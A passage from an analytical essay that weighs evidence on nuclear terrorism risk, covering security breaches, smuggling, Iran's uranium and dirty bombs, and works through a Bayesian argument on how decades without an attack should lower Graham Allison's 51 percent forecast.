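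The timing fits Allison's explanation fairly well. Al-Qaeda was still trying to buy what it believed were Russian warheads in 2002 and 2003, and no later attempt on that scale is publicly known. How much the campaign prevented depends on how serious al-Qaeda's programme was. If the Cato Institute is right that al-Qaeda had little more than an interest in the subject, the campaign had little to destroy.

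During the campaign, American forces carried out strikes and raids in at least seven Muslim-majority countries. Allison lists these operations among the factors that raised the risk, because they helped extremists to recruit. Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. By 2016 it had more money, land and people than al-Qaeda ever had, and had shown that it could manage large, long-term projects.

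Yet Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence that Islamic State had a significant nuclear weapons programme. According to a newspaper report they cite, the group spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers sell as a bomb ingredient. Some of its members secretly filmed for hours outside the home of a senior official at a Belgian nuclear research centre that held highly enriched uranium. Belgian police found the video in November 2015, while investigating that month's Paris attacks. Bunn and colleagues suggest the group might have planned to kidnap the official or his family to get into the centre, but the purpose of the filming remains unknown.

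The video counts as a near miss, though it is unclear what the men were planning. Police work stopped them without any of the barriers around the uranium being tested, but only after they had helped carry out a different attack.

### Pelindaba and Y-12

In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site near Pretoria. The site stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, much of it from the country's former weapons programme. One group of four men got through an electrified fence, evaded the alarms and reached an emergency control room, where they shot an employee. They escaped after about 45 minutes inside. The other group fled after exchanging fire with guards.

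The fence, the alarms and the guards' response all failed against the first group. The attackers took no uranium, but they apparently never went near the store, so the attack did not test its walls and locks. Nobody has established what they wanted. If they were after the uranium, this was the most serious attempt at theft by force since 2001. Even if they were ordinary burglars, the attack shows how far a determined group could have got.

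The second breach was at Y-12, the main American store of weapons-grade uranium, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at night, reached the uranium storage building, and painted slogans and splashed blood on its wall. Sensors detected them, but the guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

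The activists at Y-12 were detected, but the equipment and people that should have responded failed to do so. The building was not breached, though again nobody tried to get in. The activists had no weapons, no inside help and no plan to take anything away. Mueller could fairly say that they completed only part of one of his 20 tasks, entering the area unnoticed. But he considered a one-half chance of success at each task absurdly generous to terrorists, and three amateurs with bolt cutters did remarkably well at this one against one of the best-funded security forces in the world.

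### Insiders

Insiders can avoid many of the barriers that failed at Pelindaba and Y-12. Ilyass Boughalab worked in the most sensitive areas of a Belgian nuclear power plant before leaving to fight in Syria. Vetting either failed to detect his views or took place before he held them. In 2014, a saboteur with access to the Doel plant disabled a reactor's turbine, and the automatic shutdown worked as designed. Neither case involved bomb material, because fresh fuel for a power reactor contains too little uranium-235 for a nuclear explosion.

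In 2020 an American soldier, Private Ethan Melzer, planned an attack on his own unit, which was about to move to a military base in Turkey. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* reports that a military news site identified the base as Incirlik, where the United States keeps nuclear weapons. Melzer belonged to a violent neo-Nazi network and had joined the army to serve the network's aims. He told other members how many soldiers guarded the base and how they were armed. Recruitment checks had failed to keep him out of the army, but the authorities caught him before the attack, and a court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. He wanted to kill many soldiers, and there is no sign of a plan to steal a nuclear weapon.

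Russia has reported more direct terrorist interest in its weapons. In 2001 General Valynkin, who was in charge of guarding them, confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted storage sites whose locations were secret. A state newspaper reported two similar cases involving the trains that carry warheads. Secrecy had evidently failed, but guards may have deterred an attack, or the teams may never have had the means for one.

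### Smuggling since 2001

Police seized highly enriched uranium in Paris in 2001, in Georgia in 2003, 2006 and 2010, and in Moldova in 2011. In each case, security had already failed at the place the material came from.

The Moldovan case was the most worrying, because the smugglers seemed better organised and had a real buyer, from Sudan. Hardly any thief in the 1990s had found one. The smugglers said they could supply plutonium and nine kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Police found lists of armoured vehicles and helicopters for sale at one man's flat. Bunn and colleagues reported in 2016 that Moldovan police believed the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, was still free.

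The Moldovan uranium closely resembled the samples seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. Bunn and colleagues infer that smugglers have had a stolen stock of unknown size since the 1990s. If so, the later seizures are evidence of poor security in the 1990s and provide little evidence of how well nuclear sites have been guarded since. Better security at those sites would have come too late for this material, and only police and border controls could now stop it. Rivalry among governments has hampered a full investigation.

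The IAEA links 359 incidents in its database to trafficking or malicious use and could not determine the intent in another 1,120, according to NEI Magazine. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the agency attributes the rise to late reports of earlier cases. IAEA (2025) judged only three of the 2024 incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. In 2019 the number was six, and the trend had been downward since a peak in 2006, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

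According to the IAEA, only 14 percent of the incidents since 1993 involved nuclear material, which includes natural uranium that is useless for a bomb without enrichment. Incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium are far rarer. From 1993 to 2014, the agency confirmed 13 cases of illegal possession, sale or movement of highly enriched uranium and three of plutonium, not counting five that involved small plutonium-based neutron sources. Most cases involved gram quantities.

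The agency says that incidents with nuclear material are still declining, but the database relies on voluntary reports, and only 34 of its 145 member states reported anything in 2025. The total omits thefts that states don't notice or prefer to keep quiet.

More than half of the reported thefts happened during transport, and the share has been nearly 70 percent in the past decade. Most of the stolen material came from industry or medicine, but moving nuclear material to a safer place also exposes it to theft on the way. The last Venezuelan uranium, for instance, went 100 miles by road to a port in 2026. A short, heavily guarded journey is probably still safer than leaving the material in a neglected building for decades.

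### The end of cooperation with Russia

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions and cancelled joint programmes between its energy department and the Russian nuclear agency. Russia did not attend the last Nuclear Security Summit, in 2016. The two countries stopped sharing methods for protecting weapons and material and for identifying possible terrorists. Russia had to maintain the fences and alarms that the United States had paid for alone, and American specialists lost most of their chances to see how well it did so.

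The absence of reported thefts in Russia is therefore weaker evidence than it was before 2014. In the 1990s, American teams saw how badly some sites kept their records. If security at a Russian plant declined today, outsiders might learn of it only when the police caught a smuggler.

Agreements on reducing stocks have broken down as well. Under a deal on surplus plutonium, Russia pledged not to use 25 metric tons from its weapons programme for military purposes. It suspended the deal in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025, according to IPFM. In May 2025, the United States ended its own programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and it has offered the material to industry instead. This could increase exposure because more companies would handle and move weapons-usable material.

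In 2023 NTI reported that nuclear security had worsened for the first time since its index began in 2012. The median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. Eight countries had increased their stocks: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Roecker, an NTI vice-president, wrote that attention to nuclear security was at its lowest in decades.

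The index measures policies and conditions from public information, so it doesn't directly measure how well guards do their jobs. Published rules, for example, would not have revealed the broken camera at Y-12. The decline came from growing plutonium stocks, reduced openness, and more violence and instability. It is a reason to expect more risk, but it isn't evidence that thefts have become more common.

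International inspectors cannot fill the gap, because they do not monitor most of the material. By IPFM's figures, they monitor less than 8 of the 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium that is not in used fuel, or about 0.6 percent. In addition, their main job is to detect governments diverting material to weapons, while each state is responsible for guarding its material against theft.

### Iran's missing uranium

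Gains can be reversed quickly, as happened with Iran. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium and accepted unusually strict inspections. Allison counted this among the measures that had reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, well above the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

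Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of them. *МАГАТЭ не знает, где находятся более 400 кг обогащенного урана в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel's NEWSru.co.il, says that in November 2026 the IAEA still had no reliable information on where more than 400 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium was. If most of it is enriched to 60 percent, it contains roughly 240 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

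Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and nobody from the agency has seen it. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*).

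Diplomacy has not yet solved the problem. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that a draft US-Iranian memorandum in June 2026 required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. A week later, the head of the IAEA said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The inspectors were still waiting to visit the sites in November.

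Outsiders have lost track of the uranium, but Iran may still know where it is. It may be under rubble, where neither inspectors nor thieves can easily reach it. Iran also stored its enriched uranium mainly as a compound for use in centrifuges, so a terrorist group would have to convert it to metal before making a bomb. The larger fear is that Iran will build a weapon itself. The terrorism risk is that an insider could sell some of the uranium during a war or a change of government without outside inspectors noticing.

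### Kilograms removed and attacks prevented

Governments usually report their security work in kilograms, reactors and countries. These figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Securing material prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have tried to steal it, got away with enough of it, built a bomb and delivered it. Nobody knows the chance of the first two steps for any site.

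A rough example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of 50 converted reactors had held enough material for a bomb, and that each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing it to terrorists. Bunn estimated that a group with the material had a 28 percent chance of completing an attack (0.4 × 0.7). The 50 sites would have created a risk of attack of about 1.4 percent a year, or 13 percent over a decade, and converting them and removing their fuel would have been a major security success. If the annual chance of theft at each site was one in 100,000 instead, the same conversions would have removed a ten-year risk of only 0.14 percent.

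The NNSA's running total of kilograms removed can also mislead, because it counts weapons-grade metal together with much less dangerous material. In May 2026 the NNSA announced that it had removed the last 13.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from Venezuela, and that this reduced the risk to the American homeland. IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) adds that the material was in used fuel and only "just above 20%" enriched. It therefore contained less than 3 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, and was far too dilute for a crude one. Nobody had stolen it in the decades it sat unused after the reactor closed in 1991. The removal was worth doing, but removing the same weight of weapons-grade metal would have been much more valuable.

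Bunn and colleagues describe the threat as intentions multiplied by capabilities, minus "mitigating actions". The formula is a sensible checklist, but nobody has measured any of its three terms, so it can't show how much mitigation achieved.

The causal evidence is strongest for the removal of nuclear material, which certainly ended the risk of theft at the sites that were emptied. In Ukraine, the material was removed before the state lost control of some of its territory. The evidence that better guarding stopped thieves is weaker, because reports of theft had already fallen sharply in the 1990s, before the Americans had finished much of their work in Russia. Al-Qaeda stopped trying to buy a weapon after counterterrorism operations inflicted heavy losses, but the group's own account of why it stopped is missing. None of this evidence shows that a particular nuclear explosion would otherwise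 have happened.

A good record of foiled plots would come closer. It would list serious attempts to get a weapon or material, and the barrier that stopped each one. Analysts could then estimate how often groups try and how often they succeed. If ten real attempts had all failed, a success rate above 26 percent per attempt would be hard to believe, because the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than 5 percent (0.74^10). Bunn's estimate of 20 percent would still be plausible, because at that rate ten straight failures would have an 11 percent chance. It would take 14 failures to bring that chance below 5 percent, and Bunn knew of only three to six attempts in 2006.

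The list would have to exclude hoaxes and plots started by undercover agents, since a thief who sells to an undercover officer is evidence of weak security but not of terrorist demand. It would also need enough detail for others to check. In 2005 Russia's interior minister, whose forces guarded most of the country's nuclear sites, announced that international terrorists had planned to seize nuclear material for weapons. If true, this belongs near the top of the list, but the public evidence does not show who the plotters were, which site they had chosen or what stopped them.

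## 2014 to 2026: Two deadlines pass and analysts explain the outcome

Allison's bets expired on 31 December 2014, and he later wrote that he was happy to lose them. In a 2018 article, he asked whether the forecast behind them had been wrong and concluded that the record did not require him to say it had. He then renewed the forecast, putting the odds of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". That deadline also passed without such an attack, and he does not appear to have published anything about the outcome.

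### Why Allison renewed the forecast

Allison began with a broader question: why had no terrorist attack in the United States killed more than 100 people since September 2001? Just after the 2001 attacks, he wrote, anyone betting that this would hold for 16 years could have got odds of 1,000 to one. American intelligence agencies had ranked terrorism among the top three threats every year, yet tree limbs and other falling objects had killed 100 times as many Americans as terrorists had. Allison doubted that analysts, himself included, had "a good grasp on the fundamentals".

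To explain the puzzle, Allison considered motive, means and opportunity, and thought that all three had grown. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had given thousands of people a reason for revenge. Rifles and trucks were easy to get, and American cities were full of crowds. But he thought terrorists lacked organisation. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was one of the few who could plan and run a large operation, and al-Qaeda's advances in bomb-making seemed to come from a single man, Ibrahim al-Asiri. Allison warned that the situation could change overnight if terrorists became more competent.

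This plausibly explains the lack of conventional attacks, but it is hard to reconcile with a 51 percent chance of a nuclear one. If hardly any group could organise an attack that killed 100 Americans with ordinary weapons, fewer still could obtain uranium, build a bomb in secret and deliver it. Allison listed nine factors that had lowered the risk since 2004 and nine that had raised it, but neither list included terrorists' poor organisation, which he had just used to explain the lack of conventional attacks.

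Allison wrote more about North Korea than about any other danger. North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor that could produce plutonium, even though President Bush had warned in 2006 that the United States would hold it fully accountable for any nuclear sale. Israel destroyed the reactor in 2007, and within a year or so Bush took North Korea off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for inspections. Allison concluded that North Korea's leaders would not believe another threat of punishment. The Syrian case shows that North Korea would sell nuclear technology to a government, but it is weaker evidence that North Korea would sell a bomb to terrorists, who would be far more likely to use it and bring retaliation on the seller.

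Allison also pointed to Pakistan, which was developing short-range nuclear weapons to deploy near the Indian border. A rogue commander or a terrorist group could steal one of these more easily than a large warhead in a central depot.

He gave none of the 18 factors a weight. His gut told him, he wrote, that the odds were still better than even.

The new forecast implied a higher annual risk than the old one, perhaps by accident. Allison described it as the second toss of the coin, covering the decade from 2015 to 2024. But he was assessing the risk as of the end of 2017, when three of those years had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance over the remaining seven years works out to 9.7 percent a year, compared with 6.9 percent for the 2004 forecast. At the old annual rate, the chance of an attack in those seven years would have been 39 percent.

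### Prevention that left the odds unchanged

Allison asked in the subtitle of his article whether the world had beaten the odds or changed them. He wrote that hard-working people had "prevented the future we feared", which means they changed the odds. Yet he also defended his estimate by comparing the decade to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, which assumes the odds were 51 percent all along.

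These two defences contradict each other. If new measures cut the risk, the condition attached to the 2004 forecast was not met, and the decade without an attack doesn't test it. The world was lucky to avoid an attack if the risk stayed at 51 percent, since the measures then at best offset new dangers.

Allison defended his nearly unchanged estimate by arguing that the dangers had grown at least as fast as the defences. This is possible, since worse threats could have doubled a risk that better security had halved. But it would be quite a coincidence for so many large changes in both directions to nearly cancel out, and he offered no measurement to show that they had.

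He had given a similarly mixed assessment ten years earlier, when Rubin (2008), a columnist for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, asked him whether the threat had grown since he wrote his book. Allison credited more alert police and citizens, al-Qaeda's loss of its Afghan base, and the programme for securing Russian sites, which he called extremely successful. He still thought the risk was greater than on the day of the 2001 attacks, partly because North Korea's plutonium had grown from at most two bombs' worth to ten, and because Pakistan had tripled its weapons and material while its government grew less stable.

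But the first reason he gave Rubin in 2008 was that al-Qaeda had rebuilt its leadership and training camps in Pakistan. By 2018 he had reported that the United States and its partners had killed or captured most of those leaders. That danger had therefore shrunk a good deal, but he had not changed his odds, which suggests that his estimate was not very sensitive to evidence.

### Mauroni, and Shermer's exchange with Torres

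Mauroni (2016), in *We Need to Speak Honestly About Nuclear Threats*, interpreted the passing of the first deadline in a more reassuring way. Al Mauroni directed the US Air Force's centre for the study of unconventional weapons and wrote shortly after the last Nuclear Security Summit. He pointed out that analysts had said for at least 15 years that an attack was a question of when, yet terrorists had since had "motive, opportunity, and time" and had not carried one out.

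Mauroni attributed the absence of an attack to guarded nuclear material and well-funded counterterrorism. He also suggested that most terrorist leaders are practical people who find nuclear devices harder to make than they expected and can get what they want with ordinary weapons. The few who do look for material run into swindlers or undercover police.

These explanations disagree about how much credit the guards deserve for the absence of nuclear terrorism. They deserve less if terrorists really had the opportunity to attack, or if most groups had lost interest and there were few people to stop. Mauroni believed that the billions the United States spent each year were enough, but accepted that nobody could be sure without comparing the actual threat with existing programmes.

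He also wrote that because American officials constantly described terrorist nuclear weapons as a threat to the country's existence, any "half-awake" extremist group would have to wonder whether it should get one. Warnings could therefore increase the danger as well as reduce it, a possibility the forecasters rarely considered.

The science writer Michael Shermer was less patient with the forecasters in *Just You Wait!* (2016), a reply to an article by Phil Torres, who writes about threats to human survival. By Shermer's account, Torres argued that only luck had prevented a nuclear attack in the decade after the Lugar survey, just as luck had prevented nuclear war between the superpowers. Shermer called this the usual answer of doomsayers whose predictions fail. They can always say "just you wait", because over a long enough period the laws of probability guarantee a disaster. He objected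 that human behaviour does not follow the laws that govern dice.

He is right that terrorism has no fixed rate, but the rate could rise as well as fall. He also misdescribed the survey, which asked about a nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere, and drew answers from zero to 100 percent. He described it as a forecast of a terrorist explosion on American soil, with answers between 10 and 50 percent.

Neither of them needed to argue about luck based on that survey. Its average respondent put the chance of an attack at 29.2 percent, and so should have expected a decade without one. Luck matters much more if the true risk was as high as Garwin's 20 percent a year, which would have made ten years without an attack unlikely.

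Nobody can refute "just you wait" on its own, but if the speaker gives an annual probability, each year without an attack is slight evidence against that figure. The claim that the world was lucky can also be tested. If it is true, there should be plots that got a long way and then failed for reasons unrelated to the defences. The car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 is an example from conventional terrorism. In Shermer's account, Torres named no nuclear equivalent. Shermer credited intelligence agents with preventing nuclear attacks that were "in the offing", but did not name any either.

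### The case for a self-defeating forecast

Defenders of the early warnings can argue that governments changed course, which is a better argument than luck. In 2004 dozens of countries held weapons-usable material, some of it poorly guarded, and al-Qaeda had recently tried to buy what it believed were Russian warheads. Allison said that terrorists would probably carry out a nuclear attack if governments carried on as they were.

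The links between the warning and the action are unusually easy to trace. The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigned on the issue during the 2004 Democratic primaries, and its co-chairman, Sam Nunn, called Allison's book essential reading. Both presidential candidates then took up the issue, and Obama, who also read the book, later started the summits that helped get the uranium out of Ukraine. On this view, the decade without an attack shouldn't count against Allison, because his warning led to action that helped prevent one.

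The arithmetic is compatible with this argument. Suppose the ten-year risk would have been 51 percent without new measures, and the measures cut it to 10 percent. The chance of a decade without an attack was then 90 percent, the same as if the risk had been 10 percent all along. Because the absence of an attack does not show which case is true, the argument depends on evidence about causes, where it has three weaknesses.

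Much of the most useful action did not depend on the forecast. Allison wrote that the campaign against al-Qaeda was the main reason no nuclear attack followed those of September 2001. It began within weeks of the attacks, three years before his book. The United States would have pursued the group even if nobody had raised the possibility of nuclear terrorism.

The timing also counts against the claim that better security prevented an attack. Security in Russia was at its worst in the early 1990s, when employees were stealing kilograms of uranium, yet there was no attack then either, so those years need another explanation.

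This argument fits the second decade even less well. In 2018 Allison asked the US government to revive nuclear cooperation with Russia, keep the limits on Iran's programme, and find a way to deter North Korea from selling nuclear technology. He also wanted the summits to become permanent. A week before his article appeared, the United States had announced that it was leaving the Iran agreement. Cooperation with Russia did not recover, and there were no more summits, but the attack still didn't come. The risk may have fallen for other reasons, since earlier gains persisted and Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019. But the second warning cannot have prevented an attack by prompting governments to act, because they largely ignored it.

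### Attempts, failures and near misses

Each of the three explanations for the absence of an attack implies a different history. The table lists what one would expect under each.

| Evidence | If the risk was overestimated | If security worked | If the world was lucky | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | Few | Several, unless the defences discouraged them | Several | Bunn knew of three to six by 2006; few clear cases since |
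| Stage of failure | Early, for lack of skill or a seller | At guarded stores, at borders, or through arrests | Late, and by accident | Early, usually for lack of a genuine seller |
| Near misses | Hardly any | One barrier fails and another holds | Most barriers fail | Intruders at Pelindaba and Y-12; no known case of a group with enough material for a bomb |
| Easier attacks, such as dirty bombs | Also rare | More common where guarding is weak | Fairly common | Rare and small |

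Of the explanations for why no attack occurred, luck in the late stages of a plot has the least support in the record. There is no public evidence that any group had enough uranium for a bomb and failed only because the device did not work or a truck broke down. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both failed long before that point.

Luck may have helped prevent nuclear terrorism in the first half of the 1990s, when Russian thieves were carrying stolen uranium around in search of a buyer while Aum Shinrikyo was asking about warheads in Russia. The two groups never found each other. Perhaps they were unlikely to, since the thieves were amateurs and the sect's members were foreigners, but physical security did not keep them apart.

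It is harder to tell whether the risk was overestimated or security succeeded. A guard who deters a thief leaves no failed attempt behind, so good security can look like a lack of interest. By capturing al-Qaeda's planners, the United States may also have prevented attempts that nobody can count. Governments may also keep the most alarming cases secret, whether security worked or failed.

The last row of the table is useful for this reason. Where material is badly guarded, fences and locks cannot explain why nobody attacked.

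### Dirty bombs and the cobalt in Mosul

Radioactive sources for a dirty bomb are easier to get than weapons-usable material and often less secure, so the National Academies concluded that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear bomb. The experts in Lugar's survey had also considered a dirty bomb more likely, and their median estimate of the chance of a dirty bomb attack affecting much of a city within ten years was 40 percent. In 2018 Allison still called a dirty bomb a matter of "when, not if".

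More than 20 years after the survey, no such attack has occurred. As of 2024, the National Academies knew of no terrorist group that had acquired even a dirty bomb in the previous 15 years. Dirty bombs don't require uranium, so they should have been fairly common if locked-up uranium were the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism. Their absence suggests that something else held groups back, such as a lack of skill, good police work or a preference for other weapons.

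Terrorists quite likely prefer other weapons to dirty bombs, which limits the comparison with nuclear bombs. A dirty bomb might kill nobody at once, so a group that wants many deaths would do better with ordinary explosives, but it could still want a nuclear bomb. The absence of dirty bomb attacks is therefore better evidence about terrorists' skills and habits than about their interest in a nuclear explosion.

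Some groups have had radioactive material and chosen not to disperse it. Basayev, the Chechen commander who had caesium buried in a Moscow park in 1995, could have scattered it. According to the National Academies, he instead told reporters that he wanted to demonstrate what his side could do, and described revealing the location as a small signal of disarmament.

Islamic State had a much better opportunity. When it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, radiotherapy equipment containing cobalt-60 was in storage on a college campus there, the *Washington Post* reported in July 2017. Cobalt-60 gives off intense gamma radiation. Western intelligence agencies knew about the equipment and watched for signs that the militants would use it. Iraqi forces retook that part of the city in early 2017 and found the cobalt still in the storage room.

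For more than two years, a rich and violent group controlled the building and its contents, with no government guards to stop it. The militants may not have known what the equipment contained. They may have known but feared it, because anyone who opened the shielding could receive a fatal dose. Or they may have seen little use for it, since they already had plenty of conventional weapons.

If fear or indifference stopped them, the case supports those who think analysts overestimated the threat. If they never identified what was in the storage room, the world was lucky. In either case, guarding the material isn't what stopped them. The evidence on dirty bombs as a whole also suggests that guarding material doesn't explain the lack of attacks, although it can't rule out that police and intelligence work stopped some plots before they became visible.

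### Official warnings from 2024 to 2026

Official concern about nuclear terrorism has eased little since the two deadlines passed. In 2024 the National Academies concluded that the risk "remains significant", citing the growing number of terrorist movements, home-grown extremists in the United States, and new tools such as drones. They also warned that a nuclear-armed state could suddenly lose control of its weapons, for example after an economic collapse in Pakistan or the fall of North Korea's government, much as the Soviet Union broke up with little warning.

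These are reasonable grounds for concern, and years without an attack provide little evidence about the danger of a sudden collapse. But the judgment uses the word "significant" instead of a probability, and it covers dirty bombs and sabotage as well as nuclear explosions, so no future record could show it to be wrong.

In May 2026, Mauro Miedico, director of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, went further and said he thought the threat had "never been so high as it is today" (Lennon, *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’*). He said this was because terrorist groups had used drones and recruited experts, including specialists in artificial intelligence, which made it more possible that they would deliver a dirty bomb by drone.

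So his warning was mainly about dirty bombs, and a drone does not help a group obtain weapons-usable material. He also did not compare the present with 1992, or with 2001, when al-Qaeda still had its Afghan base. In the same article, Lennon described the threat as low-probability and high-impact. Miedico was speaking at a meeting to persuade governments to join a treaty against nuclear terrorism that 66 countries had not yet joined. He attributed the absence of attacks partly to existing mechanisms. Like Allison, he credited prevention and also thought the danger had grown.

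European warnings that summer rested on weaker evidence. Walla argued in June 2026 that two "radiological incidents" on 17 April should end any doubt that the threat was real. In one, guards at the Medyka border crossing in Poland stopped a Ukrainian woman carrying a contaminated hundred-dollar banknote that gave off 1,905 times the permitted level of radiation. This was the second such case in five months, but Walla reports nothing that connects the woman or the banknote with terrorism.

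The other incident was in London, where an Islamist group claimed in a video that it had sent two drones carrying "radioactive and dangerous carcinogenic chemicals" to the Israeli embassy (Jewish News, *Police confirm investigation after video claims Israeli embassy targeted by drones*). Police closed nearby Kensington Gardens and found several discarded items, including two jars of powder. They said the embassy had not been attacked (V2 Radio, *No hazardous items found near Israeli embassy after drone attack claim*, 2026) and that officers had found no harmful or hazardous substances (Metropolitan Police, *Kensington Gardens reopened following police search*).

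So only the Polish incident was radiological, and there is no sign that it was terrorism. The London group did show an interest in frightening people with radiation, and it got a park closed. But Walla still counted the episode as radiological two months after the police had found nothing dangerous. Walla wanted the European Union to pay for its own network of radiation detectors. Walla may well be right about the gap in Europe's defences, since the United States had paid for the monitors on the EU's external land borders, including those at Medyka.

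There is better evidence of a growing threat to nuclear power plants. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), the United Arab Emirates reported on 17 May 2026 that three drones had entered the country from the west. Air defences stopped two, and the third set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant. Radiation levels stayed normal. The government called it a terrorist attack and began investigating who was responsible. A few weeks later, a Russian drone damaged a building at a store for used reactor fuel near Chornobyl. Neither attack brought anyone closer to a nuclear explosion, and the second was an act of war by a state, but it shows how easily a cheap drone can reach a nuclear site.

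None of these officials and analysts gave a probability with a deadline, but volunteers on a public forecasting website did. Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality from a non-test nuclear detonation* (2023) lists a related question about whether a nuclear explosion by a non-state group will kill someone by 2030. In late 2025, users put the chance at 1 percent. At the annual rate implied by Allison's 2004 forecast, the chance over the same four or five years would be between 25 and 30 percent.

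## How far two quiet decades should lower an estimate

Two decades have passed without a nuclear terrorist attack since Allison put the odds of one at 51 percent. In 2018, after the first decade had passed, Allison argued that one miss by a slightly weighted coin proves very little. He was right that the record had not refuted his estimate, and it still has not. But people can have good reason to lower an estimate long before events refute it, and simple arithmetic shows roughly by how much.

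### How long a refutation would take

If each decade carries a 51 percent risk, the chance of two quiet decades in a row is 0.49², or 24 percent. The chance of four is 5.8 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for rejecting an estimate. It would fall below 5 percent after 42 quiet years, at the end of 2046, or after five decades if only whole decades are counted. That threshold is only a convention, and a 10 percent threshold would require four quiet decades, while a 1 percent threshold would require seven.

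A run of quiet years is stronger evidence against a high estimate than a low one. In March 2007, Garwin gave Congress an estimate of 20 percent a year. At that rate, the 19 quiet years since then had only a 1.4 percent chance, so if he meant a lasting annual rate, the record is strong evidence against it. The record does not rule out his alternative figure of 10 percent a year, which gave 19 quiet years a 14 percent chance. If he meant only 2007, one quiet year is almost no evidence for or against either figure.

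Allison supports his argument with a comparison from finance, asking how many years of good results it would take to conclude that a star investor has a 60 percent chance of picking the right stocks. It would take many years, because someone who is right 60 percent of the time has a record much like that of someone who guesses. One quiet decade favors a ten-year risk of 1 percent over one of 51 percent about as strongly as 35 of the investor's picks, on average, would favor skill over guessing. The comparison would suit a dispute over whether the ten-year risk was 51 percent or 45 percent, but Allison's critics thought the risk was far lower.

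### Losing confidence without a refutation

Testing Allison's estimate on its own shows only whether the record would be surprising if he were right, not whether another estimate predicted it better. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis.

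Suppose someone in 2004 thought it equally likely that the ten-year risk was 51 percent or 1 percent. A quiet decade had a 49 percent chance under the higher estimate and a 99 percent chance under the lower one. After one quiet decade, the probability that the higher estimate is correct falls to

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.99) = 0.33

After two, it falls to

0.49² / (0.49² + 0.99²) = 0.20

A third quiet decade would lower the chance this person gives the estimate of being right to 11 percent, and a fourth would lower it to 6 percent. After five quiet decades, enough to refute the estimate, that chance would be only 3 percent.

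This person's forecast for the next ten years also falls, from 26 percent in 2004 (the average of 51 and 1 percent) to about 18 percent after one quiet decade and about 11 percent after two. Two quiet decades should therefore have cut the forecast by more than half, although neither decade was very surprising under Allison's odds.

New signs of danger could restore this person's original confidence in the higher estimate after two quiet decades, but they would have to be four times as likely under a 51 percent risk as under a 1 percent risk. Allison thought he had such evidence in 2018, when he pointed to North Korea, Pakistan and the end of cooperation with Russia. All three are reasons for concern, but it is hard to see why they would be four times as likely if terrorists had a 51 percent chance of success each decade rather than a 1 percent chance.

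A single attack would change belief much more than a quiet decade does, because it would be 51 times as likely under the higher estimate. Someone whose belief in the higher estimate had fallen to 20 percent would have to raise it to 93 percent after an attack. Two quiet decades therefore don't prove that the risk is low, and anyone who lowers an estimate because of them should be ready to raise it quickly if an attack occurs.

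### Starting odds and rival estimates

The 20 percent result depends on starting with even odds and using 1 percent as the rival estimate. The next table varies both.

| Belief in a 51% ten-year risk in 2004 | Rival estimate of the ten-year risk | Belief after one quiet decade | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 82% | 69% |
| 50% | 1% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 38% | 27% |
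| 50% | 29% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | One in a million | 33% | 19% |

The starting odds matter most. Someone who was 90 percent sure of Allison's estimate in 2004 could still think it probably right after 20 quiet years. If they had been completely sure, they would never change their mind, because no likelihood ratio can reduce certainty. This helps explain why people who agree about the record can still disagree about the risk.

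The choice of rival estimate matters less, unless the rival is close to 51 percent. Against Bunn's illustrative 29 percent, two quiet decades lower belief in Allison's figure only to 32 percent. Replacing the 1 percent rival with a one-in-a-million estimate hardly changes the result. The record is therefore evidence against high estimates but does not help analysts choose among low ones.

Allison knew about the quiet years before 2004 when he chose his odds, so also lowering his forecast because of those years would count the same evidence twice. Someone forming an opinion from scratch could include them if the risk then was similar to the risk today.

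### What 25 quiet years can exclude

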